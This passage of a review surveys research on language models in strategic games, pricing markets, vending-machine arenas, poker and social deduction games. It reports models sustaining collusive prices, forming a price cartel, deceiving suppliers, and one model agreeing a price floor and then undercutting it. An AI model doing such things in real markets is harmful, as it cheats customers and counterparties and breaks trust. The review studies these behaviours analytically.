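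The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices under the business story, then under the friends story. The figures are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read them off the original charts. Snowdrift is another name for Chicken, and prisoner's delight is the game in which cooperating is the dominant strategy.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
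|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

GPT-4 went from never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to almost always cooperating, even though the prompt told it to maximise its own gains. Its written explanation, in a separate run, was that a one-off meeting leaves no chance to repair a friendship afterwards.

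Snowdrift is more revealing. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating pays $5p + 3(1-p)$ and defecting pays $10p + 2(1-p)$, so cooperating is better only when

$$1-p > 5p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

A friend is presumably more likely to cooperate than a rival executive, which is a reason to defect against the friend. GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 instead cooperated more with friends, so the friends story must have changed their goals or triggered a habit of being nice to friends, rather than improving their predictions of the other player's move.

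Lorè and Heydari found that, averaged over all five stories, the game affected GPT-4's choices more than the story did, while the reverse was true for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 distinguished only two types among the four games, playing the prisoner's dilemma like snowdrift and the stag hunt like prisoner's delight. When asked to explain its choices, it often called other games a prisoner's dilemma. Under the business story, always choosing the option that could earn 10 would produce nearly the same answers as GPT-4's, without considering the other player.

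Lorè and Heydari rated LLaMa-2 as better at telling the games apart because it cooperated at a different rate in each. That reading is generous, since in one of its explanations LLaMa-2 misread the payoffs of prisoner's delight and then reasoned coherently to the wrong answer.

A model's choices can also be stable without being good, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out. They score a model at 1 if its choices are the same under both stories. After they shrank all the effects by 30% as a precaution, GPT-3.5 scored 0.97, LLaMa-2 0.73 and GPT-4 0.65. Yet GPT-3.5 played worst of the three, since under the business story it defected 81% of the time in a game where cooperating is the dominant strategy.

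### Framing in newer models

These models are long out of date, but newer ones still respond strongly to wording. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of a vote in which everybody alive chooses A or B. In the first, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The outcomes are the same, except that the second version doesn't cover an exact tie. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second.

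The size of the effect depends on how one counts answers other than A or B. The table shows four of the 11 model families.

| Family | B, first version | B, second version | B among valid answers, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (14 models) | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT (18 models) | 9% | 71% | 78% |
| Llama (7 models) | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| DeepSeek (3 models) | 25% | 35% | 35% |

Every valid answer Claude gave to the second version was B, but more than a quarter of its answers to that version were invalid. This is the only reason Claude looks less affected than Llama in the published percentages.

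The right answer is less clear. Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, and A is never worse than B for the voter's own survival. A voter who wants to save others has to guess how the rest will vote, and the wording of the text is a legitimate clue because the others presumably read it too. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the data don't show whether any of them reasoned this way.

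Cobben and colleagues tested wording differently, by adding numerical payoffs to their high-stakes stories. The stories already made clear which outcomes each side preferred, but the numbers still raised equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models and lowered the rate of socially beneficial choices by 10.6 points. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models accounted for most of the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B changed little, and Grok 4.1 Fast's choices became less selfish.

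Models defected far more often when the researchers removed the stories altogether, but removing a story changes more than the wording. A story about autonomous weapons mentions misfires and public fear, which could be reasons to cooperate that the numbers alone don't provide. Adding numbers to an intact story had a smaller effect, but that effect is better evidence that models are sensitive to presentation.

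Some results change little when a game is reworded. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens in both versions. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the share of free riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7% in the retold version. The paper reports no significant change in behaviour. That is true of the contrast between the two models, but o1-mini's drop of a third is not small. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* retold its repeated games as a chief executive's financial decisions, and its main result held: the models' internal activity still carried more information about the opponent than their answers did.

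### When a disguise fails

Giving a game a new story doesn't rule out recall, because a model may still recognize the original game. Rada and Lisý counted how often models named tic-tac-toe in summaries of their reasoning about disguised versions of it. In a less disguised version of the number game described earlier, with the numbers 1 to 9 and a target of 15, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS 120B named tic-tac-toe in 92% to 95% of the summaries. With the larger numbers of the earlier version, they named it in 26% to 54%.

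If good play depended on recognising the game, it should have collapsed when recognition did. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's play didn't collapse, but GPT-OSS 120B dropped from 90% optimal moves on the normal board to 78% with the larger numbers. The models also wrote more per move as the disguises became harder. Recall may have been helping some of them, or the extra work of translating the disguised game may have caused mistakes, and tests with disguised games can't distinguish these explanations. Testing models on a game with no familiar original avoids this problem.

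### How GENSTRAT makes and scores a game

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, built a program that writes two-player, zero-sum card games with betting, in which each player has information the other lacks. The program starts from a random number and assembles a game from parts: a deck, private hands, rounds of betting or bidding, chances to peek at cards, and conditions that decide which round comes next. Each part has its own description, and the program combines these into a rulebook, which becomes the model's prompt.

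Many such games would be broken or dull, so the researchers simulated 2,000 deals of random play and rejected any game that was too long (an average of over ten moves each), too lopsided (one seat winning over 65% of the deals that weren't tied), or full of rounds and conditions that hardly ever mattered. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed. From these, the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible on measures such as size and how much later play affects the best current move.

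One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king in two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips and puts three chips into the pot. Some combinations of suits give a player a secret role and a look at one of the opponent's cards. After the first round of betting, each player may peek again, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and both draw another card. In the final count, a pair of jacks adds 3 points and every king subtracts 3. A player who relies on ordinary poker strategy will overvalue kings, and no existing source gives the value of the second peek.

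For scoring, two models play each deal twice with the same random seed and swap seats in between, so neither gains from a lucky seat. The result is a margin, the chips one model gains minus the chips the other gains. Each model $i$ then gets a strength $\alpha_i$, chosen so that differences in strength fit the margins $y$ as closely as possible:

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the remaining luck, and the strengths of all the models add up to zero. GPT-6 Astra has a strength of 0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B has −2.56, so the expected margin between them is 3.28. The margin counts both one side's gain and the other's loss, so GPT-6 Astra is expected to win about 1.6 chips per deal.

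Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September, marked with an asterisk below. The tournament covers 40,412 matches.

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
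| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The groups are clear, but the order within the top group is uncertain. Ranking by wins instead of chips also changes the order somewhat (the rank correlation between the two is 0.77).

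### Does rank in one game predict rank in another?

Models' average results over many games predict their results on new games well. The ranking from the 50 games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results on ten newly generated betting games and 0.83 with results on ten card games without betting, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The researchers then used the same software to build six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the pooled results from these six games. It still predicted them after the researchers controlled for LMArena, a leaderboard of general ability, but the interval for that result is wide (0.34 to 1.00).

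A single game is a weaker guide, with correlations ranging from 0.66 to 0.88 across the six new games. Some models do better or worse at particular games than their overall strength would predict. The variance from this is about a third of the variance in overall strength, and perhaps two-thirds if Llama 3.3 70B is excluded. Any sensible test would get much of the order right when comparing one very weak model with several strong ones, so these correlations are weaker evidence of whether a game can separate GPT-5.4 from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

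Because the games are new, the models can't have memorised their solutions. They can still use their general knowledge of poker, and Shadarevian and colleagues accept this because they want to measure transfer of knowledge. A game's similarity to two well-studied forms of simplified poker didn't predict how closely its results matched the leaderboard.

A model can play these games well without predicting its opponent. The researchers solved 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest broke even, which is the best possible average result against an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. But a model can break even just by avoiding moves that are bad against that fixed strategy. The models rarely randomised as an equilibrium player would, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to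 the same position.

A separate test used opponents that followed written programs. On five solved games, the researchers scored each model's response to the program from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Model | Program disclosed in the prompt | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two strong models exploited a known strategy almost perfectly in games they had never seen, so recall can't explain their success. Models showed the same strength in the guessing game, where most could best respond to an opponent whose depth of reasoning the prompt specified. Scores were lower when the strategy was hidden, partly because a single deal reveals too little about an opponent for any player to score 1 reliably. In the main tournament, written reasoning about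 the opponent wasn't associated with higher winnings, even in games where the opponent mattered most, but planning ahead was in games that called for it.

### An audit of blank answers

Testing models on a new game protects against recall, but the experiment can still contain mistakes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, had seven models play 1,855 games, including a bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They fitted λ, the quantal response measure of how reliably a player picks better-paying actions. The first version reported that bluffing converged to within 4% of equilibrium, that Kimi K2 was the only model to play the prisoner's dilemma strategically, and that plainer prompts stopped models from bluffing. They later checked their results against the raw transcripts and withdrew all three claims in a corrected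 version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

Kimi K2's result came from missing answers. The experiment limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often used them all before reaching an answer. The program that read the responses then filled in a default move without reporting an error. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and it supplied 78% of Kimi K2's moves. Defecting scores more points in any single round, so these defaults gave Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10, while every other model's was near zero. Kimi K2 also scored 5 points a round against cooperative opponents, who scored none, and it finished with the highest rating of the seven models.

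When a model failed to answer in the bluffing game, the default was to claim the lowest number. Defaults made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's answers, and it had a λ of 0.06 and the lowest rating. Failing to answer therefore looked like poor play in this game, though it had looked like excellent strategy in the other. Defaults also made up 86% of GPT-5 mini's bluffing data. The first version had also reported that models good at judging a partner's confidence were bad at bluffing, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had valid data for both skills, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun now say that their data can't show whether this is true.

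The convergence result failed because the target was wrong. Each player in the bluffing game privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. Challenging a bluff earns 4 points, and challenging an honest claim costs 2. If a claim is a bluff with probability $b$, a challenge breaks even when

$$4b - 2(1-b) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

In equilibrium, then, a third of all claims are bluffs. These bluffs come from players with low numbers, so a player holding 1, 2 or 3 bluffs two-thirds (67%) of the time. The first version gave a rate of 34% for those players because it used payoffs that differed from the program's. As a result, the models seemed to be playing the equilibrium strategy when their rate reached 35%, which was only about half the correct rate.

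The claim about wording was also an artefact. The plainer prompts produced records that lacked a field the analysis relied on, and the software reported the missing data as a bluff rate of zero, so Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to go from bluffing 59% of the time to never bluffing. In the recomputed data, its rate didn't change with the wording, while GPT-4o mini bluffed eight times as often. With only ten games per condition, these results show at most the direction of the effect.

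Publishing each model's share of invalid answers and leaving those answers out of the fit would easily avoid most of this. In GENSTRAT, the program substituted a random legal move when it couldn't read an answer, but this happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves. Reasoning models are the most exposed, so a tight token limit can make the models that reason most look like the worst strategists, or like the best if the default happens to be a good move.

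### Which results depend on wording

Skill at winning seems fairly robust. Strong models play new card games well, their average ranking carries over to other games, and they can exploit a strategy described in the prompt. Cooperation rates are much less stable, so a finding such as "GPT-4 defects in the prisoner's dilemma" means little without the story the model was given. This is probably because a player's only goal in a zero-sum game is to win, whereas a story about friends or public safety can change what counts as a good outcome. Bluffing may fall between the two, if GPT-4o mini's eightfold change holds up in a larger test.

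Framing also affects people. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, in which how often people cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market. A player who is sensitive to framing may therefore still be able to reason strategically. But an opponent can exploit that sensitivity, and Lorè and Heydari warn that a model may not recognise that the other side's friendly description of the game is a strategic move.

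## Long contests and markets with live rivals

Most opponents so far have been descriptions in a prompt, programs with written rules, or other models met for only a few moves. In a market or a long game of bluff, every player sees what the others have done and can change strategy in response. This makes a win harder to interpret, because the winner may have predicted its rivals well, played in a way that would work against anybody, or faced weak opposition.

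### Price wars between two sellers

In Bertrand competition, sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time, and every customer buys from the cheapest. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each unit costs 0.10 to supply and sellers can charge up to 0.36, mostly in steps of 0.013. Sellers tied at the lowest price share customers equally.

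If two sellers both charge 0.36, each earns half of the 0.26 margin, or 0.13 per customer in the market. A seller who drops to 0.347 takes every customer and earns 0.247. Undercutting nearly doubles that seller's profit for the period, and it continues to raise profit until prices are close to cost. When both charge 0.126, each earns 0.013, and a seller who undercuts to 0.113 would still earn 0.013, so this is a Nash equilibrium of a single round, as are the two lower prices. In a repeated market, each seller also has to predict the other's reaction, because one profitable undercut may start a long price war.

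Language models did this job in two main ways. A "full-record seller" reads the recent history, including the rival's prices, and posts a new price every period. A "summary seller" reads only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, writes a set of probabilities that a program uses to draw its prices.

Pairs of full-record sellers kept prices high. Over five runs of 300 periods, customers got 15% of the surplus, the difference between the price ceiling and the cost. With pairs of summary sellers, customers got 95% in runs of 2,000 periods.

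To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues switched to a market where the products differ slightly, so the seller with the higher price keeps some customers, and changed one feature of the full-record seller at a time. They scored prices on a scale where 0 is the one-round equilibrium and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit. The score stayed near 1 when the model wrote probabilities instead of a single price. It roughly halved when they either hid the rival's price or summarised the history, and it fell to 0.13 with the complete summary design.

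The models' written notes differed in the same way. Full-record sellers wrote about their rival in 94% of their notes, for example about avoiding a price war, while summary sellers did so in 34%. In the tests that changed one feature at a time, the share was 96% to 99% when models saw both the full record and the rival's prices, and 3% to 6% when they saw neither. What the designer puts in the prompt can therefore affect whether a model reasons about its opponent at all.

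High prices alone would not show that a seller was reasoning strategically, because it could reach them by copying its rival or by failing to notice that undercutting would raise its profit. If the notes reflect the sellers' actual reasoning, they are evidence against the second explanation. Full-record sellers sometimes rejected an undercut that would have raised their profit immediately because they expected the rival to respond with lower prices. This kind of belief distinguishes influence play from fictitious play.

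*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier pricing experiment in which models saw the last 100 periods and their own notes. The experimenters concluded that innocuous-looking differences in prompt wording could change market prices substantially. One prompt stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while another mentioned aggressive pricing and the extra sales that come from being cheaper.

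### Slow opponents and fast ones

Summary sellers also did well against older pricing algorithms. Bichler and colleagues ran ten contests of 2,000 periods against each of four learning programs, and the language model took 71% to 72% of the total profit on average. But these opponents learned slowly. Most of them learn only from their own profits, and in markets without a language model, such programs need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle on competitive prices. They were still trying high prices when the contests ended, and the model profited by charging less.

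A simple search rule explains much of this success. The rule keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts some towards prices that recently paid well, and rarely tries higher prices. It does not model the opponent, yet it reproduced the model's final prices with an average error of 0.020. A summary seller's win over these programs therefore shows that it adjusts quickly against weak competitors, which does not require predicting what a rival will do.

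Programs that use the rival's posted price were much harder to beat. In a 100-period run against a fictitious-play program, a full-record seller earned 46% of the profit overall and about 35% in the last 40 periods. Another fast learner stayed one or two steps below the model's price and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The model kept its price high for about 200 periods before giving up. A seller that accurately understood such a regular opponent would probably have changed strategy sooner.

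### Markets with mismatched models

Bichler and colleagues then paired two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One was a full-record seller, and the other read summaries but could see its rival's prices and update every period. After about 45 volatile periods, both moved to the top of the price range. In the last 100 periods, the full-record seller always charged 0.36. The summary seller charged the same price two-thirds of the time and one step less the rest of the time, which earned it 66% of the profit.

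The full-record seller earned only a third of the profit, but that was about 0.087 per customer, compared with at most 0.013 for each seller in a price war. Its tolerance of occasional undercutting could be a sensible response to a rival that would otherwise fight, or it could be passivity. A single run isn't enough to tell which.

When the researchers hid the full-record seller's price from its rival, the sellers cycled between high prices and undercutting, and the average price fell to 0.26. The less informed seller still took 71% of the profit. In similar markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, two sellers with reasoning switched off charged the maximum almost every period and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price stayed high at 0.34, but one seller took 96% of the profit. Reasoning seems to have helped one copy of the model exploit the other, but not to have helped the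 second defend itself. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

Economic theory predicts that high prices become harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows, because more of them can undercut the others. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found this with language models, using ten runs for each market size. Prices spread out as sellers joined, and the models' notes became more defensive. Bichler and colleagues saw the opposite in two runs, where three full-record sellers averaged 0.26 near the end and four stayed at the 0.36 ceiling. The ten-run results deserve more weight, but the four-seller case shows that extra rivals don't always bring a high price down.

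### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has each model run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The model must find suppliers, negotiate, restock and set prices. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each model and four arena games among the three. The table gives average final balances.

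| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. It was also far ahead when it played alone, so the simplest explanation is that it is better at running a shop. An arena result better than expected from its solo score would be evidence of skill against rivals. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its solo earnings, but four games are too few to conclude much from that. On the solo leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the margins on five-run averages are mostly $1,000 to $2,000, much larger than the $164 gap between Opus and Grok in the arena.

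These three models didn't fix prices with one another, although all three deceived their suppliers. Futurism reported in February 2026 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had formed a price cartel in the arena. In a later contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed, according to Reece (2026), who cites TechCrunch's coverage.

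This is the one-step undercut from the pricing game, preceded by an agreement meant to hold the rivals' prices in place. It works only if the others keep their word for a while, so Sol's choice makes most sense as a response to a prediction about them. It is less clear whether Sol profited. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Opus 5 as the winner, with an average balance of $11,182, but Andon Labs' leaderboard gives the same figure as Opus 5's *solo* score, so it can't show who gained from the broken agreement.

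### Bargaining over real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The models then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel, with a budget of $100 per employee, and nobody could step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

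Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in that market. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets with the same people and goods, but didn't carry out the trades. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

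The difference is real, but it is unclear which ability produced it. An Opus seller asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku seller asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The asking prices already differed by $20, two-thirds of the final $30 gap, before either model had seen a buyer's reply. Setting a good asking price requires a guess about buyers in general, which is different from working out how one particular buyer will respond.

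Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices requested by people who did so. Stronger models also got better deals in Liang and Xu's simulated negotiations. Neither experiment had human negotiators, so both compare models only with each other. The Anthropic employees were poor judges of the difference between models. They rated deals by Opus and Haiku as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the trades Haiku had made.

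### Poker, chess and Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public tournament, in which ten models played two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with private cards and bets of any size. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for 900,000 in total. As in GENSTRAT, the models played every deal twice with swapped seats to reduce the effect of luck.

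The design gives models unusually good conditions for learning about an opponent. Hands come in blocks of 100, the prompt contains every earlier hand in the block, and both players see each other's private cards after each hand, even if one folded. The prompt tells the model to start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit the opponent.

The table shows the models' winnings in big blinds per 100 hands and their ratings in Game Arena's chess tournament. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds.

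| Model | Poker winnings | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 933 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 1009 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 189 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 1297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 1325 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 525 |

The tenth poker player, DeepSeek V3.2, lost 10.1. Poker winnings add up to zero, so GPT-5 mini's losses alone raised the other nine models' scores by an average of 10.5. Without GPT-5 mini, some of the smaller profits might disappear. Grok 4 shows this most clearly, since it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. But GPT-5.2 beat every opponent in at least 57% of matches, so its first place doesn't depend on one weak player.

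Even GPT-5.2's result isn't clear evidence that it adapted to its opponents. It put money in voluntarily in 96% of its hands and folded to an opening raise only 8% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time. Playing almost every hand aggressively would beat opponents who fold too often, even if the player learned nothing about them. Overall winnings combine all 100 hands in a block, so a better measure would be whether a model wins more in the last hands than in the first, when it knows nothing about its opponent.

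Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess but lost money at poker. The chess players were roughly level in the opening, and the weaker models then lost ground and made more illegal moves. Chess also has no hidden information, so a high chess rating is better evidence that a model can calculate ahead and keep track of the board than that it can infer what an opponent is hiding.

The two Gemini models also led in Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill a player each night, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. A player's chances of winning depend heavily on its role and teammates, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,000 games to estimate each model's contribution in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their team both as werewolves and as villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1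 Fast hurt their team when they played the Seer, a villager with secret information about the other players. The researchers suggest that these models couldn't share that information without drawing suspicion.

Newer models have met in smaller tournaments. *Poker Arena* (2026) put seven models at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won a net 15,730 chips, or about 315 per tournament. Its results had a standard deviation of 715 chips, which gives the average a standard error of about 101, so its winnings are unlikely to be luck. Grok 4 gained an average of 74 chips per tournament, with a standard error of 64, and GPT-5.4 lost an average of 21, with a standard error of 71, so neither clearly differs from breaking even. The models started each tournament with no memory of earlier ones, so they had only 20 hands to learn about six opponents.

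Some researchers avoid the problem of a weak field by testing every model against the same strong opponent. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), each model plays 5,000 hands against the poker program GTO Wizard AI, and the score corrects for luck. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 a library of written poker advice and tests them against the same program. It also tests a program that follows the library without a language model, which helps separate the model's contribution from that of the advice. Scores against such a strong opponent measure how well a model avoids mistakes, but give little evidence of whether it can exploit a weaker player.

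A model can fall well short of equilibrium play and still beat some opponents. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that older models played far from equilibrium, yet GPT-4o won 41.5 and 60.5 chips over 100 games against two programs trained by machine learning and lost 22 chips to another.

### Blood on the Clocktower

Poker players can deceive each other only through their bets, but players of Blood on the Clocktower, a social game similar to Werewolf, lie in conversation and have to keep their stories consistent for days of game time. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games, which Patel ran for about $20,000.

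Every player belongs to the good team or the evil team and has a role with a special power. The evil players know who their teammates are, including their leader, the Demon, while the good players know only their own roles. Each day everybody votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills a player. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins by killing the good players first. In Patel's games, one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team.

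GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came out on top, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Elo formula converts a difference in ratings into an expected share of wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-430/400}} \approx 0.92.$$

Astra should therefore win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. This is a large gain in seven months, but it doesn't show that Astra is better at predicting other players, because a model that remembers more of the conversation and makes fewer mistakes with the complicated rules would also win more.

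The individual games are better evidence. In one, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a role on the good team that gets information about who is evil. Its teammate Alex had a power that would still help the evil team after his death, so he suggested that the Demon accuse him, and the town executed him. A good player whose role revealed the identity of executed players then truthfully announced that Alex had been evil. That made the Demon look like an honest Investigator. It became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

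For the plan to work, Alex had to predict what good players would infer from *true* information. He made that prediction in advance, telling the Demon privately that he was expendable, especially if another player's power could confirm his role and back up the Demon's story. This is stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because Alex described the change in the others' beliefs before it happened.

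In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good team included the Saint, whose execution would lose them the game immediately. The town had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died. She joined the calls for his execution and argued that if the game continued afterwards, the Saint must be lying and should be executed next. The Saint accepted this as fair, and the Demon used his last words to support her argument.

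The evil player had already noted in private that the town would be unable to know about the succession. Her trap depended on the Saint falsely believing that the game would end when the Demon died. She could predict this belief, and the Saint didn't question it. This is a false-belief story in which one character has to create the situation and then exploit it.

Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often. He also reports that the matches exposed limits in the models' long-range planning. Every member of a team was a copy of the same model, so some of the smooth teamwork may come from shared habits, which helped copies match each other's answers in the coordination games.

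A separate public leaderboard, Clocktower Radio, has models play the same game in mirrored pairs of matches. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 led with a rating of 1747 to MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 1743, but each rating had a margin of error of more than 100 points. Kimi won 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. MiMo played only 26 matches, so the gap between its two win rates is uncertain. Separate scores for each team are still useful because a model could be much better at exposing lies than at telling them.

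### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

In all of these contests, researchers have to infer the models' predictions from their play or written reasoning. Payne (2026) measured predictions directly in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players first forecast the other's next action, then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The actions ranged on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (all-out nuclear war), but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

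Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the models generally accurate, but judging their accuracy requires a baseline, such as a forecast that repeats the opponent's last action. Accuracy had little to do with winning. In the games without a deadline, Claude won all six against its rivals and GPT-5.2 lost all four, though their average errors differed by only 12 points. GPT-5.2 lost mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated.

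In scenarios with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games and Claude won two of six. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when time was running out, and its opponents kept expecting restraint. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. On the final turn of one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack, and GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that opponents never saw it coming. But the study also quotes Gemini, in another game, warning that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, though Gemini still forecast something milder.

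On the final turn, GPT-5.2 signalled level 725 and chose level 725, and the simulation's random accidents then raised the attack to 1000. Payne presents this attack as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for bluffing, but the record supports that only partly. Gemini did misjudge GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 didn't deceive it on that turn.

Each pair of models played so few games that the win rates are weak evidence of which model is the better strategist. The forecasts are more useful because they show that a model can predict an opponent accurately for many turns and then fail as soon as the opponent has a reason to behave differently.

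### A business simulation without a live opponent

A test can look strategic but require little reasoning about other players. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, an exercise for business students. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established battery technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one that brings in the rest. The score combines total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. The researchers compared the models' results with those of 249 MBA students.

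OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. Models from mid to late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than both these earlier models and the students. They made high profits from the established business but invested too little in the new technology.

The player gets information about competitors but doesn't play against another model or student. The main difficulty is deciding how much profit to give up now for uncertain growth later. A low score is therefore evidence of weak planning under uncertainty or of putting profit ahead of growth. It doesn't show that a model is bad at predicting rivals. GPT-5.2, a later member of the GPT-5 family, had the best poker results on Game Arena.

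## Why changing strategies are hard to test and hard to handle

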